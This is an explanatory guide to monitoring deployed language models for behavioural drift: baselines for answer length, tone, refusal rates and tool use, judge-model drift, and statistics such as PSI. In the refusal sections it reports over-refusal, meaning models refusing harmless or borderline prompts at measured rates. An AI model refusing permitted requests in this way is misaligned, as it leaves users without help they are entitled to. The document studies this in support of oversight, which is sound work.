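# Behavioural monitoring of deployed language models: baselines, drift detection and comparison with reference models

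## What is behavioural monitoring, and why does a model change under the same name?

Behavioural monitoring means measuring what a deployed language model does (how long its answers are, what tone they take, how often it refuses, which tools it calls) and comparing those measurements with an earlier record or with another model. It complements the older practice of server monitoring, in which engineers track uptime, error rates and response times. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction between "operational" monitoring, which checks whether service is consistent across the infrastructure, and "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. Based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, the report concludes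 that the field's methods and vocabulary are at an early stage.

A company that runs its support assistant on a rented model may find that the answers have become shorter and more guarded, with apologies where there used to be explanations. Yet its code hasn't changed, requests still succeed, and answers arrive in the usual time. Something similar happened to GPT-4 in 2023. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put sensitive questions to the March and June versions and found that the share GPT-4 answered fell from 21.0% to 5.0%. The March version explained its refusals at length, while the June version only apologised. For GPT-3.5, the share rose from 2.0% to 8.0%. The researchers interpreted the GPT-4 result as a gain in safety and a loss in explanation, so a change in behaviour need not be a fault, but someone has to notice it before anyone can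 judge it.

Server monitoring misses such a change because a request that returns a curt refusal still counts as successful. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that, after a quiet model update, sometimes ignores its instruction to list non-stop flights first. No error appears, and weeks pass before anyone connects the falling satisfaction scores with the update. Quality scores can also miss a change. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation rounds while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

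### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability. A token with a 50% chance has a logprob of about −0.69, and one with a 1% chance has a logprob of about −4.61. Some providers return logprobs with the answer. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their logprobs.

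Temperature is the setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low $T$ concentrates the probability on the highest score. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and always takes the likeliest token.

The provider is the company that hosts a model and answers requests, and an endpoint is one address at which it serves a named model. The operator is whoever runs a product built on the model, whether or not they made the model. A system prompt is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The harness is all the software around the model, which consists of the system prompt, tools, memory handling and settings.

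A baseline is the recorded distribution of a behaviour over a reference period or a reference set of prompts. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how the system answers the same kind of input. Input drift is a change in what users ask while the system stays the same.

### What lies behind a model name

On a hosted service, the same model name can refer to different configurations over time. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the provider assembles the configuration when a request arrives, and that providers update its parts on their own schedules. The table lists the main layers of the configuration and who can normally inspect each one. Here, an "operator" is someone who rents the model from someone else, and an "outside customer" is a person or firm that only sends requests and reads answers.

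| Layer | A change that leaves the name alone | Provider | Operator | Outside customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | Further training, or storage at lower numerical precision | Yes | Only if the provider announces it | Only if the provider announces it |
| System prompt | A new instruction to keep answers brief | Yes | Own prompt only | No |
| Retrieval (documents that software looks up and adds to the prompt) | A rebuilt search index | If it runs the search | If it runs the search | No |
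| Safety filters | A stricter threshold for blocking | Own filters | Own filters, and sometimes a flag from the provider's | The refusal at most |
| Inference software (the programs that run the model) | A faster method of calculation | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware | A different type of chip | Yes | No | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to another version or data centre | Yes | Rarely | No |

A company that makes its model, hosts it and runs the product can inspect every row. An operator that rents the model can inspect little beyond its own harness, with partial exceptions. For instance, OpenAI's API marks an answer when the provider's content filter has removed something from it.

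Providers sometimes disclose that a model name is a pointer. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API under the same name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024, and that the name referred to ten documented releases over nineteen months.

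Many providers sell dated names, often called snapshots, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", for customers who want a steadier model. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned or dated names, five documented how to pin one, and two published a list matching each general name to its current snapshot. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. A single rater scored public documents and API responses, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The counts therefore cover what companies disclose and do not measure how often models changed. Offering such confirmation seems technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they do.

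### Why identical requests get different answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently even when nobody has changed anything. Above temperature zero this is expected, because the software picks tokens at random. Answers also vary at temperature zero, so monitoring has a minimum level of noise that no customer can remove.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues published in September 2025, reports that the same matrix multiplication on the same data, run a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU), gives exactly the same result every time. It therefore disputes the common explanation that a model's outputs vary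 because the GPU's many parallel units finish in random order and so add in random order.

A customer's answer depends partly on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The fastest way to split up the sums depends on the batch size, so the software adds in a different order for small batches than for large ones. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism and adds that the resulting small discrepancies carry forward from layer to layer and from token to token.

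Most of these discrepancies are too small to matter, except where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that token, the two runs are continuing different texts, so their answers can diverge further.

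Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the calculation routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. A provider that sells answers by volume therefore has an obvious reason not to use them by default.

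Hardware is another source of variation, since a provider may spread requests over different kinds of machine. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,190 tokens, compared with 211 for a non-reasoning model of similar size. Those runs used a common 16-bit number format, and the variation on that problem set disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

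The length result matters for monitoring because length is among the easiest things to record. A single reasoning answer that is thousands of tokens longer than last week's is weak evidence of a change. An average over thousands of answers is far steadier, so monitors compare distributions rather than individual replies. Some infrastructure changes are visible in those distributions. In December 2025 the hosting company Parasail switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that their monitor, which sees only an endpoint's answers, flagged a change, and that Parasail then confirmed the switch.

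### What the system_fingerprint field can and cannot show

For a time, OpenAI seemed to give customers a direct way to tell the two cases apart. Each API response included a short code, the system_fingerprint. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The code would change when the customer altered the request, or when OpenAI updated its systems, which "may happen a few times a year".

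Ristea and Mavroudis tested how steady the code was by collecting 69,600 values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in runs of 100 and intended only time to vary, so every request used the same prompt, account, network address and seed (a number that makes random draws repeatable), with the temperature set to zero.

| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
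|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated names gave somewhat more consistent codes than general ones, but none came close to giving a single code. Even for the most consistent name, two requests picked at random from the two months would carry the same code less than one time in five. The researchers kept everything on their side constant, so the variation must come from the provider, which means that a dated name does not fix the serving configuration.

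The code depends on both weights and infrastructure, and OpenAI has never published exactly what goes into it, so a new value might mean a retrained model or only a different group of machines. The study's count of 223 therefore does not show how many times the weights changed. It also does not show how many times the answers changed, because the study did not compare the texts that came with the codes. A matching code does not guarantee a matching answer either. In OpenAI's own 2023 demonstration, five requests with the same seed, temperature zero and the same code produced four different texts. An alarm on every new value would go off constantly and give an operator little information. OpenAI now marks both the seed setting and the fingerprint field as deprecated, so the remaining evidence is the model's behaviour.

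### Where the data come from, and what to compare them with

One source of monitoring data is production traffic, the real requests of users and the answers they receive. It covers what people do with the product, including uses nobody thought to test, and it passes through the whole harness. But users' questions change over time too. If answers get shorter in the week a phone app launches, the model may have changed, or people may be typing shorter questions on their phones. Real requests also rarely repeat word for word. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests grouping them by meaning, which assumes that requests within a group are interchangeable.

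The other source is a probe set, a fixed list of prompts that someone sends at intervals to see whether the answers change. Because the prompts stay the same, a difference in the answers cannot come from input drift, though it can still come from the noise described on the previous pages. Anyone with access to an endpoint can run a probe set, including a customer who cannot see other people's traffic. But a probe set covers only what its author put in it. If the operator sends the probes straight to the provider's endpoint, they also bypass the operator's own system prompt and tools, and so miss any fault there.

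Either kind of data needs a standard of comparison, usually the system's own past. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the distribution of a behaviour in period $t$ and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, *A Distributional Framework* allows a comparison with the previous period, $D(\hat{p}_t, \hat{p}_{t-1})$, or with the first baseline, $D(\hat{p}_t, \hat{p}_0)$. If a refusal rate starts at 4% and rises by half a point a week, it reaches 9% after ten weeks, but each weekly comparison shows only half a point, which could easily pass for noise. The comparison with the first baseline shows the full five-point rise. However, that baseline becomes outdated as the operator makes deliberate changes, so somebody has to decide when to replace it.

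Comparing a model with its own past cannot reveal a fault that was there from the first day. If a shopping assistant has always favoured one brand, its record will show no change. To find that kind of bias, the operator needs a reference model, a second model whose answers to the same prompts serve as the standard. If the two models' answers differ, the operator needs further evidence to tell which model is at fault.

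## How are length, tone, refusals and tool use turned into a baseline?

A monitor reports differences from its baseline, so the reference period has to be typical of how people use the product. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to collect initial production data that cover busy periods, quiet periods and seasonal patterns. If people ask a support assistant mostly about invoices on weekdays and deliveries at weekends, a baseline that runs from Tuesday to Thursday would make every Saturday look like a change. A baseline of several whole weeks would avoid this. A new product's baseline can't include a yearly pattern such as tax season, so the operator should expect some false alarms in the first year.

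### Dividing the traffic

A single baseline for all traffic can hide a change that affects only part of it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a drop in quality within one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers to an expensive judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers). A monitor with a separate record for each topic detected it at the same rates. Languages and customer groups need separate records for the same reason.

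Refusal rates can also change over the course of a conversation. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 60 questions to nine commercial models. Each question called for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when the question opened the conversation, and 65.8% of the time when the user had first asked for a more extreme version, which the model usually declined. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. These questions all follow one template, and the increase for Opus 5 disappeared on prompts from public benchmarks, so the numbers don't apply to ordinary traffic. They do show that a baseline built from opening messages may not fit later ones.

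Each division leaves fewer requests in each group. Ten tasks, five languages and four customer groups give 200 combinations. With 20,000 requests a week, the average combination has 100 requests and, at a refusal rate of 2%, two refusals. A practical compromise is to keep separate records for the largest groups and for those where a fault would do most harm, and to pool the rest.

Within each group, the operator should store the whole distribution of each measure, because the average can stay the same when the answers change. If every answer is about 300 tokens long and then half shrink to 100 while the other half grow to 500, the average is still about 300. The average tone score can also stay the same if some answers become very warm and others very cold.

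The operator also needs a probe set from the first day, because the old system may not be available to test later. The set should include prompts from each main task and language, and the operator should send them both through its own harness and directly to the provider. Answers vary by chance, so each prompt should be run several times. Leshin and colleagues use 800 very short requests for each round of measurement. When their monitor flags a change, it adopts the latest round as the new baseline. This stops one change from setting off alarms indefinitely, but if the change is a fault, the fault becomes part of the baseline. An operator who copies the method should therefore keep the original baseline as well.

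### Length

The usual measure of an answer's length is its token count. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have a different count after a change of model. An operator who expects to switch models can also record the number of characters or words.

The operator computes a median and an upper percentile from the individual counts. The median describes the typical answer. The 95th percentile is the length that 95% of answers do not exceed, and it rises when a minority of answers become longer. The mean is less informative because it mixes several effects. Suppose 90% of replies are ordinary answers of 200 tokens and 10% are refusals of 30 tokens. The mean is 183 and the median 200. If refusals double to 20%, the mean falls to 166 while the median stays at 200. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that answers had become 9% shorter, although neither ordinary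 answers nor refusals had changed in length.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, the study discussed in the previous section, found that the average length of GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions fell from 652 characters in March 2023 to 141 in June. This was partly because GPT-4 answered fewer of the questions and partly because its refusals became shorter. An operator has to record the lengths of answers and refusals separately to distinguish these two effects.

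Much of a reasoning model's output is hidden from the user, and a change in the hidden part affects cost and waiting time even if the visible answer stays the same. On OpenAI's models, hidden reasoning and visible text share a token budget. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text when the budget was below 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5 mini returned none below 2,048. In a log, an empty reply can be mistaken for a very short answer or a refusal, so Jordan counted a reply as a failed call if it stopped at the token limit with fewer than 400 visible characters. A useful length record therefore includes the visible tokens, the reasoning tokens and the reason the model stopped.

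### Tone

Tone has no natural unit, so the operator first has to choose which qualities to measure. For a support assistant, these might be apology, warmth and hedging. Each needs its own score because an answer can be both warm and evasive.

A classifier is a small model trained to sort text into fixed labels, such as "apologetic" and "neutral". The operator runs it on every answer and records the share that falls under each label. It takes little compute, and its behaviour stays the same unless someone retrains it. But it may not suit the product. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made refusal classifiers are trained on generic datasets and may miss the patterns of a particular application. A tone classifier trained on film reviews would probably have the same problem with bank letters.

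An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Leshin and colleagues convert each answer to an embedding, and for each prompt they compare the distances between old and new answers with the distances within each group. If old and new answers are further apart than answers from the same period, something has changed. The method needs no labels and can detect changes nobody defined in advance. However, embeddings also vary with topic and wording, so they work best on answers to identical prompts. A large distance also doesn't show whether the answers became colder, longer or full of bullet points, so somebody still has to read a sample.

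A judge model with a written rubric is the most flexible way to measure these behaviours. A rubric for apology might give 0 for no apology, 1 for a single apology that fits the complaint, and 2 for repeated or needless apologies, with an example of each. The examples matter because a bare request to rate tone from 1 to 5 doesn't define what each score means.

How far one can trust the result depends on the question. *Blind Refusal* (2026) compared a judge model with two human reviewers on 200 cases in which users wanted help to get around a rule. It reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

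$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If 95% of answers contain no apology, a judge that never reports one agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. In *Blind Refusal*, kappa was 0.89 and 0.93 for whether the model had helped, deflected or refused. It was only 0.59 and 0.51 for whether the answer showed "engagement", and 0.56 and 0.50 for whether harm was involved. The judge reported both qualities too often. Judging tone is more like answering these more subjective questions than identifying a plain refusal, so an operator should check each tone scale against human labels before relying on it.

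### Refusals

A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests. The difficulty lies in recognising a refusal.

The oldest method of detecting refusals searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and it can miss them because of small differences in typing. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 model wrote curly apostrophes, which did not match patterns containing straight ones. The problem affected 134 of o3's records and none of GPT-4o's, so an operator who switched from GPT-4o to o3 without correcting the patterns could have recorded a false drop in refusals.

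The phrase's position in the answer also matters. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a phrase filter flagged 67 responses, of which 63 were real refusals. In all four errors the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantial answer, while all 54 responses that opened with the phrase were refusals. However, Jordan shows that checking only the opening words is unreliable for some models. On a large set of test prompts, a filter of this kind gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two judge models had to agree, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. The filter undercounted refusals by Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model tends to refuse in a conversational style.

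A constant measurement error is less of a problem for monitoring than a changing one. Suppose a model refuses 4% of requests and a phrase list catches 36% of those refusals. The recorded rate is only 1.4%, but it still doubles if the true rate doubles. If an update then changes only the wording of refusals and the list begins to catch 90% of them, the recorded rate jumps to 3.6%, even though the model refuses no more often.

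Several recent papers have checked automatic detectors against human labels. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase list with a guard model, a small model trained to classify safety-related text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested text patterns on requests from people who defend computer systems, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a phrase list and the classifier WildGuard. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) and *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) checked general-purpose judge models.

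| Work | Detector | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | Phrase list | Found 36% of refusals, with no false positives |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | Guard model | Found 84% of refusals and classified 88% of the other answers correctly |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Text patterns | 80.0% agreement, with too many refusals counted |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Phrase list | 90.0% agreement |
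| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | WildGuard | 96.3% agreement |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | Judge model | 95 of 100 correct |
| *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* | GPT-4o as judge, three labels | 81.1% agreement |
| Jordan | Two judge models that agree | 91.0% agreement |

Trained classifiers and judges beat phrase lists in both direct comparisons, but the rows are not a ranking. *Beyond a Single Direction* used only 50 responses. The WildGuard figure covers only responses on which the human annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Jordan chose responses where errors seemed likely, so 91.0% may understate ordinary performance. In seven of the eight errors in that check, the judges called an answer a refusal and the human reader did not. An operator can use these papers' methods but has to measure the error rate on its own model's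 answers.

Much of the disagreement concerns partial refusals, where the model gives a weaker version of what the user wanted. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two trained annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. A better judge model can't resolve this alone, because people don't agree on these cases either, but the operator can write down a rule for classifying them and apply it consistently.

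Published rules differ on whether an answer with the key details removed counts as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an on-topic answer to a harmful request as a refusal if the model has removed the usable details. Jordan's rubric has a separate label, "partial", for answers that withhold the core of the request. If 5% of answers are outright refusals and another 3% are stripped-down answers, the first rule gives a refusal rate of 8% and Jordan's gives 5%. Both rubrics separate clarifying questions from refusals. Jordan's also covers false premises. If a user asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer and the model replies that none does, the answer counts as compliance because it gives the user the correct information. If the user asks for an advertisement that makes the claim and the model only corrects the premise, the answer counts as a refusal.

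Some refusals come from a provider's filter, which can block the request before the model answers or block the finished answer afterwards. Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to Opus 5. The provider's input filter stopped 794 of them, and the model wrote 790 refusals. A monitor that examined only the model's text would have missed about half of what users experience as refusals. The API response usually contains a stop reason or an error code that identifies the block, so filter blocks and model refusals can be counted separately. If the total rises, the separate counts make it possible to tell whether the filter or the model is responsible.

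Refusal rates should also be measured separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose 90% of requests are harmless and the model refuses 2% of them, while it refuses 90% of the harmful ones. The overall refusal rate is 10.8%. An update then raises refusals of harmless requests to 4% and lowers refusals of harmful requests to 72%. The overall rate is still 10.8%, although the product has become less helpful and less safe. Real traffic isn't labelled for harm, so the two rates are easier to measure on a probe set of prompts known to be harmful or harmless.

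It is useful to include some harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. In Jordan's tests, Anthropic's smaller model Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection of such prompts, and 32.8% of those in the harder OR-Bench-Hard. Improvement is hard to detect when the refusal rate is already near zero, as is worsening when it is near 100%. Models also respond inconsistently to prompts near the boundary between answering and refusing. When Jordan resubmitted harmless or controversial prompts that a model had refused once, between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, were refused on some attempts and answered on others. Looser rules for handling disputed labels raised those shares to between 21.8% and 34.5%. This part of the probe set therefore needs more than one answer per prompt.

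### Keeping the judge model fixed

If a judge model scores tone and refusals, replacing the judge can move the baseline even when the product stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured how much scores can move by having consecutive versions of three open-weight models score the same 348 machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The table gives the shift in the average score in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. The anchors are 48 proposals they set aside for calibration.

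| Change of judge | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the other proposals | Pairs with tied scores | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter, may be chance | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 86% | 59% |

On a tone scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a shift like Qwen's would raise the average by about a quarter of a point on the day of the judge upgrade, and a dashboard would show a warmer assistant. The Mistral result is worse, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading only the comments would not have noticed a problem. The same version could still tell good from bad when reviewing code, so a judge that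 is reliable on one task may not be reliable on another.

The remedy depends on the kind of change. If all scores moved by a similar amount, a correction can make the old and new scores comparable. If the order of the items changed, no correction of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to score the stored answers again. If the judge no longer distinguishes between items, the operator should not use it. To find out which case applies, Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 calls on items of known quality. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the same thresholds gave matching diagnoses on two later pairs of hosted models. Their items were research proposals, so the shifts may be larger or smaller for customer conversations.

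Freezing the judge is simplest with an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, where the operator can fix the weights, prompt, temperature and software. With a hosted judge, using a dated model name helps, but OpenAI's fingerprint codes showed that parts of the system behind it can still change, so the operator needs a way to detect changes in the judge.

Li describes a way to tell whether an alarm comes from a change in the judge or in the product. People label a fixed set of answers before monitoring starts, and the current judge rescores items from this set at regular intervals. The method tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label. Because the answers and labels never change, the gap can shift when the judge changes but not when the product gets worse. If the gap shifts before the product's scores do, or within a set interval afterwards, the method attributes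 the alarm to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the alarm to the product. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The scores moved by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method attributed the alarm correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases it scores change. For example, a judge that handles English refund requests well may do poorly when a product opens in Brazil, and the old labelled examples would miss this because none of them is in Portuguese. The operator therefore needs both the fixed set, to check whether the judge has changed, and a regular sample of recent answers with fresh human labels, to check whether the judge still agrees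 with people on current traffic.

When an operator has to replace a judge, they can run the old and new versions on the same stored answers and rebuild the baseline with the new version. This works only if the operator kept the answers and not just the scores, and keeping answers may conflict with privacy rules.

### Tool use

Tool calls need no judge, because the harness records each one as it happens. The basic measures are the number of calls per task and the share of each tool. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of records from agents that develop research ideas, defines the share of tool $f$ as

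$$p_f = \frac{n_f}{\sum_{f'} n_{f'}}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of calls to that tool. Reading made up 51.2% of the calls in its records and retrieval 36.5%. Other products look entirely different. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million calls by coding agents on the software platform GitHub, with an average of 45.6 per session. File operations account for 39.9% of them and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, for 37.4%. In the tests of *STAGE-Claw* (2026), shell and session tools account for 79.8%. There is no normal tool mix to copy, so each operator has to measure its own.

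The number of tool calls depends heavily on what counts as one call. *RecreationWorld* (2026) notes that a shell command can include several actions and still count as one call, whereas each click in a graphical interface counts separately. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving the same models the same office tasks through different interfaces. The figures below come from a simulated software company and combine results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

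| Interface | Median calls per task | Successful calls | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools for each function | 14.0 | 93.3% | 16.2% |
| Shell only | 12.8 | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Short programs that call the separate tools | 8.8 | 65.2% | 3.8% |

A monitor might report the fall in the repeat rate from 16.2% to 0.3% as a large improvement in the model, although only the interface had changed. Even a line of documentation can change tool use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that coding agents used some tools almost only when the project's instruction file mentioned them. Every tool record should therefore include the version of the harness and of its instructions.

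More calls per task can also mean that more tasks are failing. In *TensorBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 made 66 calls in successful attempts at a programming task and 115 in failed ones, while Claude 4.7 made 69 in both. Recording successes and failures separately shows whether the agent now works differently or just fails more often. Equal call counts can also mislead. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) points out that one call may be a quick look at a file, while another may hand a whole job to a second agent, which took almost a minute in some tests. The slowest tools were not always the ones that failed most often, so time and failures need to be recorded separately.

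Failure records are more useful when they include causes as well as counts. In *STAGE-Claw*, 53.3% of failed shell and session calls came from errors in the command or script, and 59.5% of failed file operations came from a missing file or path. If missing files suddenly become the main cause of failure, a folder has probably been moved. The logs can also contain errors. *IdeaTrail* found that 723 of its records used the same call identifier more than once, so software that matches results to calls by identifier alone could attach an error to the wrong tool.

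The order of tool calls adds information that each tool's share of calls lacks. An agent that reads a customer's file and then sends an email has the same tool shares as one that sends the email first, but only the former can have used the file in writing the message. The operator can record order by counting pairs of consecutive calls, or by noting which tools come first and last. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed two million calls from coding agents with real users. The tool that agents use to finish planning made up 14.7% of the last calls before the agent wrote its reply, but it would look negligible in a baseline of shares alone because it made up only 0.1% of all calls.

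#### A worked example with the population stability index

To compare two sets of shares, many monitoring tools use the population stability index (PSI). Banks use it to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people on whose data they built a credit model. If $q_j$ is the baseline share of category $j$ and $p_j$ the current share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

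Suppose an office assistant has three tools, and its use of them changes as follows.

| Tool | Baseline share $q$ | Current share $p$ | $p - q$ | $\ln(p/q)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.0182 |
| Read | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send email | 10% | 20% | +0.10 | 0.693 | 0.0693 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0875 |

By a common rule, values below 0.1 count as no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and higher values as a substantial change. The rule finds no substantial change here, even though the share of calls that send email has doubled. Of the three actions, only sending email affects other people and cannot be undone.

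*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes other weaknesses of the rule. It ignores the number of observations and categories, although both affect how large the index becomes by chance. The index is also infinite if a category appears in only one of the two periods, as happens when an agent receives a new tool. An operator can avoid this by reporting new tools separately.

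The same review discusses alternatives, which give different results for the office assistant. One takes the largest relative change in any category, $\max_j |p_j - q_j|/q_j$, which here is 1.0, or 100%, and comes from the email tool. This measure would raise the alarm, but it would give the same value for a tool that went from 1 call in 10,000 to 2. Another is the overlap, the sum of the smaller share in each category. It is 0.9, meaning that 90% of the two distributions coincide, so the change looks harmless. A third averages the standardised change of each category, weighted by its baseline share. It comes to 0.16, above the suggested limit of 0.1, so it would raise the alarm. But it would point to the wrong tool, because search contributes 0.12 of the total and email only 0.03.

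None of these formulas accounts for what a tool does or for the total number of calls. If the assistant goes from 10 calls per task to 20 and each tool's share stays the same, the index is 0 even though the number of emails per task has doubled. For tools that send messages, spend money or delete data, the operator should track the number of calls per thousand tasks, and use an index only to summarise the other tools.

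### The 2023 ChatGPT study and the dispute over it

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, the best-known early comparison of this kind, also shows how easily people misread a behavioural record. Besides the sensitive questions, it covered seven other tasks, all with the temperature at 0.1. For each task the researchers recorded a main score, the length of the replies in characters, and how often the March and June versions gave different final answers. The table shows some results from the paper's October 2023 revision.

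| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Prime or composite number, characters | 638.3 | 3.9 | 730.4 | 891.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle, accuracy | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Opinion survey, share answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
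| Medical exam, accuracy | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Code that ran without editing | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |

The researchers also measured random variation in one case. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed. Two runs of the same version differed by only 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains little of the change.

The length figures help explain the drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version usually ignored the instruction and answered with a single word, so the instruction made almost no difference to its accuracy.

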